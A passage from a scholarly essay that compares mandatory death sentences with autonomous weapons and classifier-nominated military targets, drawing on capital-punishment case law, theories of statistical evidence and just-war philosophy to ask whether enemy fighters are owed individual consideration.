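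People who write a targeting algorithm, or who switch on an autonomous weapon, decide to kill "in advance, in the abstract". They have hypothetical situations in mind and cannot know the full circumstances in which the weapon will fire. Heyns sees the same fault in a legislature that requires judges to sentence everyone who meets certain criteria to death, and he cites paragraph 8.2 of *Thompson* for the view that such a law violates the right to life.

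Heyns also cites a 2006 decision in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. He thought the law was wrong partly because parliament had decided in advance that a certain category of people could be killed. This example fits less well than the death sentences, because the German law allowed the minister to act but did not require it. Someone would still have had to decide about a particular aircraft on the day.

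Heyns describes two thresholds for using force in war. The attack must be legal, and a human must also judge it necessary and warranted in the particular case. He illustrates the second with Franz Stigler, a German pilot who met a badly damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Stigler could have shot it down and qualified for a medal, but he escorted it to safety. An autonomous weapon programmed to attack enemy bombers would have had no basis for sparing it.

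He makes large concessions, though:

- A court has time, while a decision in war responds to an emergency.
- Commanders may attack categories of people according to their status or conduct, without showing that each one poses an immediate threat.
- Someone must deliberate at some point in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before every shot.
- Weapons under "meaningful human control" are acceptable, and armies may even have a duty to use them if they spare civilians.

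Heyns admits that nobody has settled what meaningful human control requires. He thinks people could have it even if they only programmed the weapon and could override it afterwards, provided they had enough time to do so. His example is a senior commander in a building full of civilians. Bombing the building might be lawful, but a weapon that could enter and attack only the commander would spare the civilians. Heyns thinks this could be acceptable because a human has identified the specific target, the space is confined and the attack follows soon after the launch.

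In that example, people decide in advance that a man will die, and a machine carries out the decision. Heyns accepts this, but he rejects attacks in which no human being has judged that force is warranted in the case at hand. His objection therefore cannot be to advance decisions as such. It cannot be to categories as such either, since he accepts attacks based on status. On this view, a strike on a machine-nominated person is acceptable if the officer who approves it really judges that force is warranted in that case.

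### The duty to decide

Heyns borrowed part of this reasoning from Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found a campaign for robot arms control in 2009. Asaro's principle, published in 2012, is that nobody may take human lives without an informed and considered human decision about those lives in each use of force. This is stricter than Heyns's version, which allows one act of deliberation to cover many shots. As Heyns summarizes Asaro's argument, soldiers have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they have no such authority to delegate to a machine.

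Ordinary warfare poses a problem for Asaro's principle because a gun crew that shells a trench knows nothing about the individuals in it. Asaro could answer that an officer considered that trench at that time. But then a "considered decision regarding those lives" can be a decision about whoever is in a certain place, which means the officer has considered a category. The principle still rules out a weapon that finds a trench to shell on its own, but it does not guarantee that anyone is considered as an individual.

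Asaro also recognized that having a human in the process is not enough unless that person has time, training and relevant information, and is accountable for the result. In his view, someone who approves a stream of listed targets on a screen under pressure may be no better than an automaton. Capital law supports this point, since Woodson's jurors were human but had no lawful power to spare him once they had found him guilty. If the analogy with mandatory sentences holds, adding a person to the targeting process does not answer the objection unless that person can act on what they learn.

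The law professors Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti reached a similar position in 2016 without relying on criminal punishment. In *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare*, they start from administrative law, which governs how officials use public power. In many legal systems, an official who has discretion may not bind himself to a rigid rule and must consider each case with an open mind. They argue that an army at war has a comparable duty because it is an executive body that wields power over individuals. An autonomous weapon can only apply choices that people made before they launched it, so an army that uses one gives up discretion it is supposed to keep exercising.

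Basing the argument on officials' duty to consider unusual cases avoids the awkward step from convicted prisoners to enemy soldiers, because officials owe that duty to people who have done nothing wrong. The duty also demands less, since an official may normally follow a general policy as long as he is willing to listen to someone with an unusual case. In targeting, it would let an officer approve strikes on nearly everyone who met a fixed description if he stayed alert for exceptions.

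### The argument in numbered steps

Nobody in this literature sets out the whole argument in a form that reaches machine-nominated targets. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. A mandatory death sentence is wrong even if the prisoner is guilty and a free choice would also have ended in death.
2. It is wrong because lawmakers decide in advance that everyone in a category must die, and nobody with the power to spare the prisoner considers him.
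3. This is a reason against deliberate killing by a state in general, not only against punishment.
4. An autonomous weapon kills whoever matches a description that people fixed in advance, and nobody with the power to spare the target considers him.
5. So it is wrong to use an autonomous weapon against a person, even a lawful target.
6. If an officer approves a machine-nominated strike only because the person matches the description, nobody has considered that person either.
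7. So that strike is wrong for the same reason.

The capital cases firmly support the first premise but not premise 3, which extends the argument from courts to war. In *Thompson*, the Committee asked whether an "exceptional form of punishment" was appropriate for a particular offender. That question makes no sense for an enemy soldier, because attacking him is not a punishment. Heyns instead defends premise 3 by appealing to dignity. He argues that every person is entitled to treatment on his own merits, and that someone who loses his legal protection from attack still keeps his dignity. A reader can accept this as an ethical claim and still doubt that the law requires such treatment, because lawyers disagree about how far human-rights law governs combat.

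Premise 2 also combines three complaints: that someone made the decision too early, that the decision rests on a category, and that nobody considered the person. All three usually apply to a mandatory death sentence, but they can apply separately.

Suppose an officer studies one man's file for weeks, orders his death, and launches a weapon that finds him a month later. The decision concerned him as an individual, but it came too early to reflect anything he did in that month. Suppose instead that a soldier sees a man in enemy uniform and shoots at once. The soldier decided at the last possible moment, but relied entirely on a category. Finally, suppose a court drew lots on the morning of an execution to choose which of its convicted murderers would die. The choice would be made late and without sorting the prisoners by category, but also without considering any of them as individuals.

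Of these complaints, American capital law treats only the failure to consider the individual as a fault in itself. Legislatures may write sentencing rules in advance and use categories to decide who is eligible for the death penalty, as long as the sentencer can still consider the individual defendant. Heyns mainly objects that the decision is made in advance, but in the cases he relies on, that mattered only because it left the judge with nothing to decide.

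### What changes when a human approves the strike

Human approval resolves most of the complaint about timing. The developers chose the training examples and the staff set the threshold in advance, but those choices determined whose names would come up, and an officer then decides about each name. The complaint still applies if a long time passes between approval and attack. In a 72-hour planning cycle, a fighter approved as a target on Monday may be wounded and in a clinic by Wednesday, and someone has to be able to notice this and call off the strike.

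The complaint about categories still applies in full, because an officer who asks only whether the man belongs to the armed group is applying a category, however carefully he checks. The same would be true if analysts had found the man using paper files and a telephone. The complaint is therefore about status-based targeting, which the law of war has long permitted, and removing the software would not resolve it.

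The complaint about consideration still applies if the officer's only task is to confirm the label and a confirmed label leads to a strike. He is then in the position of the North Carolina jurors, whose guilty verdict determined the sentence. He has more power than they had if he can confirm that the man is a fighter and still decide against a strike. American doctrine gives commanders that power, since the targeting process does not oblige them to attack a validated target. Whether an officer has the time and information to use it is a question about the quality of the review.

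### Eligibility and selection in targeting

The two stages of a capital case, eligibility and selection, show what the analogy can prove. In war, eligibility corresponds to whether the law of war allows an army to attack a person, and selection corresponds to whether to attack someone who is certainly a lawful target.

Mistaken identity is an eligibility problem. Suppose software nominates 100 people as fighters, an officer approves them all, and 10 turn out to be civilians. That error is serious, but it resembles convicting an innocent man, and *Woodson* was not about innocence. The capital rule, if it applies to war at all, adds something new for the other 90, whom the software and the officer identified correctly.

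So an argument from *Woodson* does not depend on whether targeting software makes mistakes. The objection to automatic killing would remain even if a perfect classifier removed every wrongful nomination. Heyns therefore separated the question of accuracy from the question of whether machines should decide. The two questions overlap in practice, because an officer who reads a man's file to decide whether to spare him may discover that he is a shopkeeper with a fighter's old telephone. But this supports individual consideration only as a check on errors, and that reason for it would no longer hold if some other check caught more of them.

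Timing matters more to eligibility in war than in court. A jury can settle a defendant's eligibility once, because facts such as whether a murder took place during a robbery don't change. A fighter can stop being a lawful target within minutes, for example by surrendering, so an attack decided on too early can kill someone who is no longer a lawful target. Heyns's worry about advance decisions is strongest in such cases, where it concerns hitting the wrong person rather than mercy.

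Armies do have a selection stage, but they use different criteria from a sentencing jury. A commander chooses among lawful targets by their military value, the risk to his own forces and the likely harm to civilians nearby, none of which resembles mitigating evidence. A conscript who hates the war and a volunteer who loves it may be equally useful to the enemy, and the commander doesn't need to know which is which. An officer who considers a fighter closely and approves the strike because the man is valuable to his unit has made an individual decision of a kind, but he has not weighed the sort of mitigating evidence that Woodson's jury should have been able to consider.

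Heyns's remedy also falls well short of the capital standard. He wants a human in the process who might hold back, as Stigler did. But the target has no right to be heard, and nobody has to give reasons for killing him. This discretion is much closer to a pardon than to a sentencing hearing, and in *Thompson* the Committee held that the chance of a pardon was not enough. Heyns can reply that less is owed in war because it is an emergency, but he would then need an argument other than the capital cases for how much is owed.

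Even if premise 3 is granted, the analogy shows at most that an army does wrong when it kills a correctly identified fighter whom nobody had the power to spare. By that standard, using autonomous weapons would be wrong, and so would approved strikes in which the officer may only confirm a label. A strike would not be wrong merely because software suggested the name, since capital law itself lets a fixed rule decide who is eligible for a death sentence, so long as people then choose whether to impose it. But jurors in a capital trial decide eligibility on evidence about what the defendant did, and a classifier's score may be a very different kind of evidence.

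## Whether a classifier's score is evidence about the individual

Critics of targeting software object that it treats people as members of a category. An engineer could reply that a classifier may use hundreds of facts about one person, far more than a tired analyst would read. Both can be right, because "individualized" can mean that a decision uses many facts about one person, or that whoever makes it is open to facts that no rule foresaw.

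Ohio's law in *Lockett* permitted only three reasons for mercy, so it was individualized only in the first sense. If the law had listed three hundred reasons, judges would have learned much more about each defendant, but it would still have failed if a defendant offered a relevant fact that was not on the list.

A conventional classifier has the same limit. Suppose a classifier scores telephone users by whom they call, where they sleep, how often they change SIM cards and two hundred other measurements. A man who delivers cooking gas to fighters' houses gets a high score. If no input records what people do for a living, his job cannot lower the score, even though a neighbour could easily explain why he visits those houses.

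Newer software weakens this contrast. A language model can read an analyst's note that the man delivers gas, even if no developer anticipated gas deliveries. But someone must first learn the fact and write it down. Unlike a capital defendant, who has lawyers whose job is to find such facts, the man has nobody to look for them on his behalf.

### The right to be an exception

The computer scientists Cen and Raghavan (2022) observe in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that every rule learned from data fits some people badly. Nobody can list those people in advance, because anyone who could would correct the rule. Cen and Raghavan therefore argue that a decision-maker should not presume that the rule suits the person being judged. The greater the possible harm, the more the decision-maker must do to rule out that this person is an exception. When the possible harm is severe,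 the decision-maker should start by presuming that the person is one. The law of war similarly presumes, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian.

A person can be an exception for reasons other than being rare in the training data. The model may be too simple to capture the real pattern, or developers may train it in one country and use it in another. The data may also lack the one fact that separates two kinds of people, as with the gas man and a fighter who visits the same houses.

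Cen and Raghavan propose that a decision-maker assess first how much harm a decision could do, then how much relevant information the rule uses about the person, and finally whether the remaining uncertainty is low enough to justify that harm. The second test, individualization, is mainly about using more information, and they doubt that this is enough. They note that current methods mostly work with fixed inputs, while a judge who learns late that a defendant has dependents can take that into account.

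More information can even make a prediction worse. If a medical model compares each patient with similar past patients, adding height and weight for every year of life leaves fewer similar patients to base the prediction on. Some uncertainty also remains however much data the model has, because the outcome has not happened yet. Cen and Raghavan imagine officials deciding at a child's birth whether to lock it up for life as a future murderer, and think that no amount of information available at birth could justify doing so. Targeting is easier in this respect because someone could discover whether a man belongs to an armed group today, although whether he will still be fighting when the missile arrives remains a prediction.

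They treat capital sentencing as a legal precedent for their right. They read *Woodson* as rejecting a rule that regularly produced exceptions, meaning defendants whom the rule would condemn and a judge would spare. This reading is a little narrow, because the plurality's objection also covered defendants whom any judge would have condemned. But the right they propose is as broad as that objection. In their view, a court that sentenced people by coin flip would violate the right even when the flip gave the correct answer.

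The proposal is harder to apply to a strike because Cen and Raghavan want people to be able to contest a decision afterwards, in a procedure modelled on American employment-discrimination suits, and someone killed in the strike can't do so. Only the proposal's advance requirements would still apply. Before an attack, the staff would have to justify relying on the score for this person and tell the approving officer how uncertain the score was.

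Their tests also deal mostly with mistaken labels. Even when a classifier correctly labels someone a fighter, its score doesn't indicate whether there is a reason to spare that person.

### What precision leaves out

Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. The staff run a classifier on everyone and consider two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
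| Fighters flagged | 27,000 (90%) | 21,000 (70%) |
| Other people flagged | 9,700 (1%) | 1,940 (0.2%) |
| Fighters missed | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Names on the list | 36,700 | 22,940 |
| Precision | About 74% | About 92% |

Precision is the share of flagged people who are fighters. Because 970,000 people are not fighters, even a 1% error rate among them produces more than a quarter of the names on the longer list.

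Each precision figure is an average over a whole list, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular person on the list is a fighter. Raising the threshold removes 13,760 people, of whom 6,000 are fighters and 7,760 are not. So a man whose score falls between the two thresholds is probably not a fighter, even though he is on a list that is 74% correct. An officer who knows only the list's precision would give him the same odds of being a fighter as the man with the highest score.

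The odds also depend on how many other people in the territory are fighters. Suppose the staff use the same classifier, with the same error rates, in a region where only 3,000 of 1,000,000 adults are fighters. At the lower threshold it yields 2,700 correct names and 9,970 wrong ones, a precision of about 21%. A man there with the same calls and movements is much less likely to be a fighter.

Even a score that accounts for all this is the same for everyone with the same data. If nine in ten people with the gas man's data are fighters, 90% is a reasonable estimate for him until somebody talks to the neighbour, but it leaves out the fact that matters most about him.

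In *Defending the Boundary*, a study for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, Brehm (2017) calls this "calculated blindness" to individual circumstances and compares it with automatic death sentences. She also argues that accepting a percentage of wrong targets in advance differs from knowing that some artillery shells will go astray. Her argument concerns autonomous weapons, which would attack the people on the list. When an officer must approve each name, the threshold determines only how many innocent people's files reach him, and how bad that is depends on how well he checks them.

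### Gatecrashers, prisoners and cabs

Philosophers of law have argued for decades about whether a high probability can be enough to act against someone. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (Schauer 2021) traces much of the debate to a 1977 example by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people watch a rodeo that issued no tickets, and only 499 of them have paid. Each spectator is therefore 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher. A civil court normally requires only a probability above 50%, yet most people think the organizers should lose if they sue a spectator chosen at random.

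In a criminal version with a higher probability, 99 of the 100 prisoners exercising in a yard attack a guard. The other prisoner takes no part, and nobody can tell which one he is. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, which is higher than the precision of either list above, but most philosophers would still refuse to convict him.

*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) describes a weaving taxi that forces Mrs. Smith off the road at night. She could not see its colour, but six of the ten cabs in town belong to Red Cab. Thomson suspects that people hesitate to hold Red Cab liable because its market share has no causal connection with this accident. A witness's report that the cab looked red would have one, because the cab's being red would explain what she saw. A witness may supply this link even if she is less reliable than the statistics. Thomson argues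 that a jury that reaches the right verdict without such a link is merely lucky. She also thinks that the more someone stands to lose from a mistake, the surer one must be of having the link.

Thomson accepts that statistics can sometimes be individualized evidence. For example, if the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, the figures can be individualized evidence for a rejected applicant's claim of discrimination, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection.

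A classifier's score could count as individualized evidence, depending on its inputs. Suppose one man scores highly because his phone joins a rocket unit's network shortly before every launch. His membership of the unit would explain that pattern. Another scores highly because he is 24, male and lives in a district full of fighters. Those facts would be true whether or not he had joined the fighters.

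Thomson's account does not clearly separate these men. She also accepts evidence of something that would have caused the event, such as a drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening. Living among recruiters might likewise cause a young man to join. She requires an "appropriate" causal connection, so how much a profile can prove depends on which connections count as appropriate.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, instead test whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who relies only on million-to-one odds to conclude that his lottery ticket lost would conclude the same if it had won. Someone who checked the numbers in a newspaper probably would not, so his belief is sensitive, even if the chance of a misprint makes him just as likely to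 be wrong.

This test separates the two men better. If the first had never joined the rocket unit, his phone would probably not have been on its network. The second would be 24 and living on the same street whether or not he had joined, so the software would have flagged him either way.

A low rate of false alarms does not make a nomination sensitive. At the higher threshold the classifier correctly rejects 99.8% of non-fighters, but most of them never resembled fighters. Sensitivity depends on whether it would also have rejected this man if he had not joined the group, when he might still have had the same brother in it and the same friends on his phone. To judge this, an officer has to know which inputs produced the score, and with many models that is hard to find out.

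Enoch and colleagues argue that sensitivity should matter to the law mainly because of incentives, not for its own sake. If courts convict people on statistics about their group, a person gains less by obeying the law, because the statistics will be the same whatever he does. Similarly, in war, a young man who expects the software to flag him whether or not he joins an armed group has one less reason not to join.

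None of these theories is generally accepted. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) offers counterexamples to the causal test and the sensitivity test. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistics alone can sometimes justify a verdict. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their own account but doubt that theories of knowledge should settle legal policy.

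### Whether all evidence generalizes

Schauer has long argued that the contrast between statistical and individual evidence is overstated. A court believes a witness because people who say they saw something usually did see it. *What it means to respect individuality* (Liu and Liang, 2020) quotes his 2003 book's description of apparently individualized analysis as "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". On this view, an analyst reading a file and a classifier scoring it do much the same thing. The analyst sees a man carrying a rifle beside known fighters and relies on the generalization that such men are usually fighters too.

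This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a score is illegitimate merely because it generalizes. But Thomson could accept it, because she requires a causal link while allowing that our confidence in that link may ultimately rest on statistics. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) also concedes that all evidence relies on generalizations, but argues that a profile is not specific to the case and so is no evidence of guilt at all. That conclusion seems too strong for targeting, since living in a fighters' district does make membership somewhat more likely, though a home address is still a different kind of evidence from a radio intercept.

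In his 2021 paper, Schauer argues that the rodeo and the prison yard are not real paradoxes, because courts start with a particular act and ask whether the defendant committed it. Each of the 501 gatecrashers entered separately, so a random spectator has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having made any particular illegal entry. Similarly, if one prisoner stabbed the guard, a prisoner picked at random is only 1% likely to have done it. It is unsurprising that a court refuses to convict on such low odds.

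Schauer's argument may well resolve the puzzle for courts, but not for targeting. A prosecutor must prove which prisoner used the knife, whereas an army that attacks people because they belong to a group starts with a particular man and needs to know only whether he is one of the 99. An attacker must identify something the person is doing only when targeting a civilian for directly participating in hostilities.

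Brehm describes courts that resisted this kind of reasoning in peacetime. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, German police searched data on 200,000 to 300,000 people for terrorist "sleepers", using criteria such as age, faith and country of birth. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2006 that such a search required a concrete threat rather than a general threat of terrorism. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia, whose police had taken measures against a human-rights activist because his name was in a database of potential extremists. But Brehm accepts that the law of war leaves room for targeting by category, so these rulings support objections to police profiling much more than objections to profiling enemy forces.

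### Sharing out the risk of error

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) ask how much risk an army may impose on people it has no right to attack. They call the required reliability the tolerance level. Engineers, for example, build a bridge to withstand a certain load and a certain size of flood, and nobody expects it to survive everything. For some products, a single failure can't show whether they meet that level. If a malaria drug makes one patient hallucinate, a regulator has to know how many others took it without trouble.

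They set two conditions for autonomous weapons. The weapons must expose the enemy's non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. If both hold, they think an army could permissibly use a weapon that sometimes attacks a non-combatant, and that there may be no one to blame if the non-combatant dies.

Simpson and Müller consider how risk is distributed as well as how many people die. In an example they take from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 of them will die. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11 but raises the risk fivefold for a million people. Simpson and Müller object to the second policy because those million people could reasonably reject it. They think autonomous weapons can avoid this problem by lowering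 the risk for all the enemy's non-combatants.

A classifier might make civilians safer on average while putting some of them at much greater risk. Suppose that human analysts wrongly nominate 0.3% of the territory's non-fighters, evenly spread, while the classifier at its higher threshold wrongly nominates 0.2%, or 1,940 people. If 1,500 of those people come from a group of 10,000 couriers, relatives and shopkeepers who share the fighters' routes and contacts, members of that group have a 15% chance of being wrongly nominated, fifty times their chance under human analysts. Simpson and Müller say that an army must be able to justify the risk to each person it affects, so it would have to measure errors for groups like this as well as the average.

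Their test can show whether a classifier treats civilians fairly, but it offers nothing to a fighter the software has correctly identified, because they assume that combatants have no complaint about being attacked.

### Predicting dangerousness

American capital law also relies on predictions, which complicates using it as an argument against statistical targeting. In *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that asked jurors to predict whether a defendant would be violent in future. Jurek had argued that nobody could make such a prediction, but the three justices who wrote the lead opinion in *Woodson* replied that judges already predict behaviour when they set bail, as do parole boards when they release prisoners. They considered it essential that the jury have all the relevant information about the defendant.

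In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Court allowed very poor predictions as evidence. Thomas Barefoot, whom Texas executed in 1984, had murdered a police officer. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him answered a hypothetical question about a man with his history, and one of them, James Grigson, put the chance of future violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that about two in three of psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong. The majority observed that the association did not claim psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and trusted cross-examination and opposing experts to expose bad predictions.

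By the association's estimate, the psychiatrists' precision was about 33%, less than half that of the longer list in the example above. Their method also resembled a classifier's, since they took a fixed set of facts and gave an answer that would apply to anyone who matched those facts.

Later studies found predictions of dangerousness to be even less accurate. The Texas Defender Service, which represents prisoners facing execution, traced 155 Texas prisoners whom prosecution experts had called dangerous. Its report, *Deadly Speculation* (2004), found that only about 5% later committed a serious assault in prison. *Gazing into the Crystal Ball* (1989), by Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen, followed Texas prisoners who had left death row after courts or governors lifted their death sentences. These prisoners were not notably more violent than murderers whom juries had spared the death penalty.

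Tight security may have prevented some of the violence the experts expected, and nobody can know what these prisoners would have done if they had been free. But serious assaults are rare even among convicted murderers. Most predictions of a rare event are false alarms unless the method is very accurate, just as the classifier mostly flagged the wrong people in the region with few fighters.

Judges have since begun using software in ordinary sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had consulted a risk score whose method was a trade secret, and the defendant argued that using it violated his right to an individualized sentence. The state's supreme court rejected the challenge but said that judges should not let such a score determine a sentence. Cen and Raghavan object that the court relied on the tool's average accuracy without asking whether the tool suited Loomis. Still,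 both *Jurek* and *Loomis* allow a prediction as one piece of evidence for someone who can also consider the rest. An officer could use a classifier's score in the same way.

*Buck v. Davis* (2017) set a limit on what may go into a prediction. Duane Buck's own lawyer called a psychologist who thought Buck was unlikely to be violent in future but listed his being black as a statistical factor that made violence more likely. The Court ruled for Buck by six votes to two because his lawyer had failed him. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are".

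The Court objected to the use of race, not to group statistics in general. Its reasoning would exclude ethnicity as an input to targeting, and arguably surnames or dialects that stand in for it. Roberts's broader principle is harder to apply, because the law of war allows an army to attack an enemy soldier for what he is.

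## Whether an enemy fighter is owed individual consideration

One objection to comparing automatic death sentences with targeting is that mitigating evidence is irrelevant in war. Such evidence helps a court decide what a murderer deserves, but an army attacks an enemy unit to stop it from fighting, whatever its members deserve.

Woodson's own case shows how strong this objection is. If Waxton forced him to join the robbery, Woodson was less to blame, and a sentencer could have spared him for that reason. A conscript whose officer beats him and threatens to shoot him unless he loads rockets is no more to blame than Woodson was. But the people those rockets threaten have as much reason to stop him as they would if he had volunteered.

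### Killing without blame

The law of war does not make killing depend on blame, so an army may kill an enemy soldier whom it could not punish for fighting. If it captures him, his status is also enough to justify holding him until active hostilities end, when the army must release him. Brehm explains that an army may intern prisoners of war as a category, but generally needs an imperative security reason and a decision about the particular person before it interns a civilian. The law of war therefore requires individual decisions in some cases, but not before an army bombs an enemy barracks.

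When soldiers can be attacked for their status, their uniforms also help to protect everyone who isn't wearing one. If attackers had to judge their enemies on merit, a reluctant conscript might gain protection, but a civilian who had campaigned for the war might lose it. The same rules apply to aggressors and defenders for a practical reason. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that if a soldier's duties depended on whose cause was just, armies would comply less and people would suffer more.

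The best-known moral defence of this arrangement is *Just and Unjust Wars*, in which the American political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) argues that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill, even if one side's war is criminal. He finds the idea in soldiers' letters and memoirs, whose writers often came to believe that the enemy soldier was "as blameless as oneself" and trapped in a war he did not make. On this view, soldiers may be attacked because they are dangerous, and you may defend yourself even against a man who threatens you through no decision of his own. In a passage quoted in *The Traditional Theory of the Just War*, Walzer writes that soldiers lose "their title to life and liberty" simply by fighting, although they have committed no crime. The Open University's *The moral equality of combatants* notes that philosophers sometimes call this "material non-innocence".

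Walzer in effect grants every soldier the strongest mitigating case a defendant could offer, yet still permits the enemy to kill him, so a hearing about the soldier's character could add nothing. Even the exceptions to this permission have little to do with merit. Walzer thinks it wrong to cut the throats of the wounded or to shoot men who are trying to surrender, and the obvious explanation is that they are no longer a threat.

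But the legal rule lets an army attack many people who are not dangerous at the time, such as soldiers who are asleep or retreating and clerks who have never fired a rifle. So the rule rests on a generalization about soldiers, just as North Carolina's law rested on a generalization about first-degree murderers. A particular soldier can be an exception because he is less dangerous than the others or because someone could stop him without killing him, not because he is less guilty. If an enemy fighter is owed individual consideration, it would most likely concern facts like these.

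How much turns on such facts depends on the target. Take three people:

- A conscript in uniform is marching in a column towards a town.
- A member of an armed group is asleep at home, and nobody doubts that he is one of its fighters.
- A man with no uniform has calls and movements from which analysts infer that he belongs to the group.

### Responsibility for the war

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006), argues that people do not lose their rights merely by being dangerous. If a malicious stranger attacks you and you fight back, you become a threat to him, but you keep your right not to be attacked. The same is true of soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion, so the invaders who kill them are killing innocent people, however carefully they avoid harming civilians.

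McMahan then considers whether anything about war changes this. Boxers agree to be hit, but it would be absurd to think that people whose country has been invaded agree to be killed by the invaders. If someone holds a gun to your head and orders you to fight a stranger to the death, the coercion may excuse you to some degree, but it gives you no right to kill the stranger. He makes an exception for Roman gladiators who would both have been executed if they refused to fight. Each could see beforehand that it was better for one of them to survive than neither, so each was permitted to try to kill the other. He thinks armies are almost never in that situation, because commanders almost never kill all the soldiers who refuse to fight. The closest modern parallel he finds is captors sending units of armed and often drugged children to fight one another.

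A defender of Walzer might say that soldiers would agree in advance to rules that let both sides fight, since none of them can know which side will be in the right. McMahan answers that they would do better to agree to fight only if they can each reasonably believe their cause is just, because there would then be fewer unjust wars and fewer soldiers would die.

In his wider work, McMahan holds that people are liable to attack if they are responsible for an unjust threat. Mitigating evidence is then relevant again, since a soldier who fights under duress or out of ignorance is less responsible than one who fights for profit. McMahan devoted one lecture to whether such excuses require the other side to hold back, and another to whether civilians can be morally liable to attack. The second question reveals a drawback of the approach, because if responsibility decides who may be killed, some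 civilians may be more liable than some soldiers.

The theory changes little in practice for the conscript in the column. If his side's cause is just, McMahan thinks it is wrong to attack him at all, and studying his life history first would not make it right. If his side's cause is unjust, any coercion he faced counts in his favour, but the town's defenders cannot find out about it and have to stop the column anyway.

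The sleeping fighter is a better case for the theory because there may be time to learn about him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that has operated in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings those children carried out. An abducted fifteen-year-old asleep in a hut has as strong a claim to mercy as almost any defendant in a capital trial. If responsibility matters, killing him should require much more justification than killing Kony. Yet the law of war, as usually read, permits attacks on both if both are fighters.

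When analysts pick out a man from data, his calls may show that he knows fighters and perhaps that he is one. They give very little evidence of why he joined, so a classifier trained to detect membership leaves out the fact McMahan cares about most.

In *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), McMahan separates what he calls the deep morality of war from the laws of war. He accepts that the laws should for now treat both sides alike, and he does not want armies to enforce his theory. His argument is a serious challenge to Walzer's claim that posing a danger is enough to make soldiers lose their right not to be killed. I find it hard to see why people should lose their rights by defending themselves in war when they don't elsewhere.

 
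But it does not establish that an army legally owes the conscript anything.

### Wars against named people

Some lawyers think practice has already moved towards the individual. In *Targeted Warfare* (2013), the American law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes argue that uniforms used to identify the enemy, but no longer do in wars against groups such as al-Qaeda. To detain or kill a man in ordinary clothes, a government has to show what he in particular has done or what role he plays. They think this pushes armies towards court-like procedures. In *The Individualization of War*, an essay from about the same time, Gabriella Blum of Harvard describes a broader change. Lawyers once treated war mainly as a contest between states, but they increasingly treat the people caught up in it, soldiers included, as individuals with rights of their own, so the rules of war begin to resemble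 those of policing.

This accurately describes how the United States came to justify killing a known bomb-maker. But the individual facts in such a case mostly help prove that he is an enemy fighter, or an important one. In a capital trial, such facts would bear on eligibility and the prosecution's side of selection. His file may run to hundreds of pages without anyone having looked for a reason to spare him.

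Practice has also moved away from individual consideration. Brehm discusses "signature strikes", in which drone crews attack people because their behaviour fits a pattern. Critics object that the patterns do not match the legal definition of a target, and that they put men of a certain age and religion in certain places at much greater risk. In Ukraine, small drones let an operator chase one soldier and watch him die. The Past's *War Classics* cites this war as the clearest illustration yet of Walzer's statement that soldiers are "subject to attack at any time". The operator may see the individual soldier more closely than any rifleman would, but the soldier's membership of the enemy army is still reason enough to kill him.

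The trend hardly affects the conscript, whose uniform still marks him as a target. The attacker may compile a file on the sleeping fighter by name, but it will mostly cover his rank and his attacks. The trend matters most for the man identified from data, because he has no uniform and the attacker needs other evidence of his role. On Issacharoff and Pildes's account, a profile that would fit his neighbours equally well should not be enough.

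Blum had gone further in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* (2010), proposing to change the law so that attackers would have to consider how much of a threat a soldier actually posed and, when feasible, capture or disable him instead of killing him. This would give even some uniformed soldiers a claim to individual treatment, but states have not adopted the proposal.

### Checking that he is a fighter

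The law already requires attackers to consider individuals to some extent. Under the First Additional Protocol, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is a civilian. If they remain in doubt, they must presume that the person is a civilian.

States disagree about how much doubt is needed before a person must be presumed a civilian. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. The Pentagon denied in its 2015 law of war manual that customary law contained any such presumption. In a 2023 revision, it reversed this position and told commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the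 available information indicates otherwise.

The law also sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Brehm reports that the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher suggested an autonomous weapon could have an adjustable one. That would at least make the choice visible, since someone would have to decide whether an 8% chance of killing a civilian counts as doubt.

Other lawyers emphasize that circumstances change. Peter Margulies derives a duty of "dynamic diligence" from the rules on precautions. Under this duty, people would have to limit where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates and check it frequently, but they would not have to authorize every target in advance. Brehm goes further, concluding that people must exercise active and constant control over each attack so that they can notice and respond to changes.

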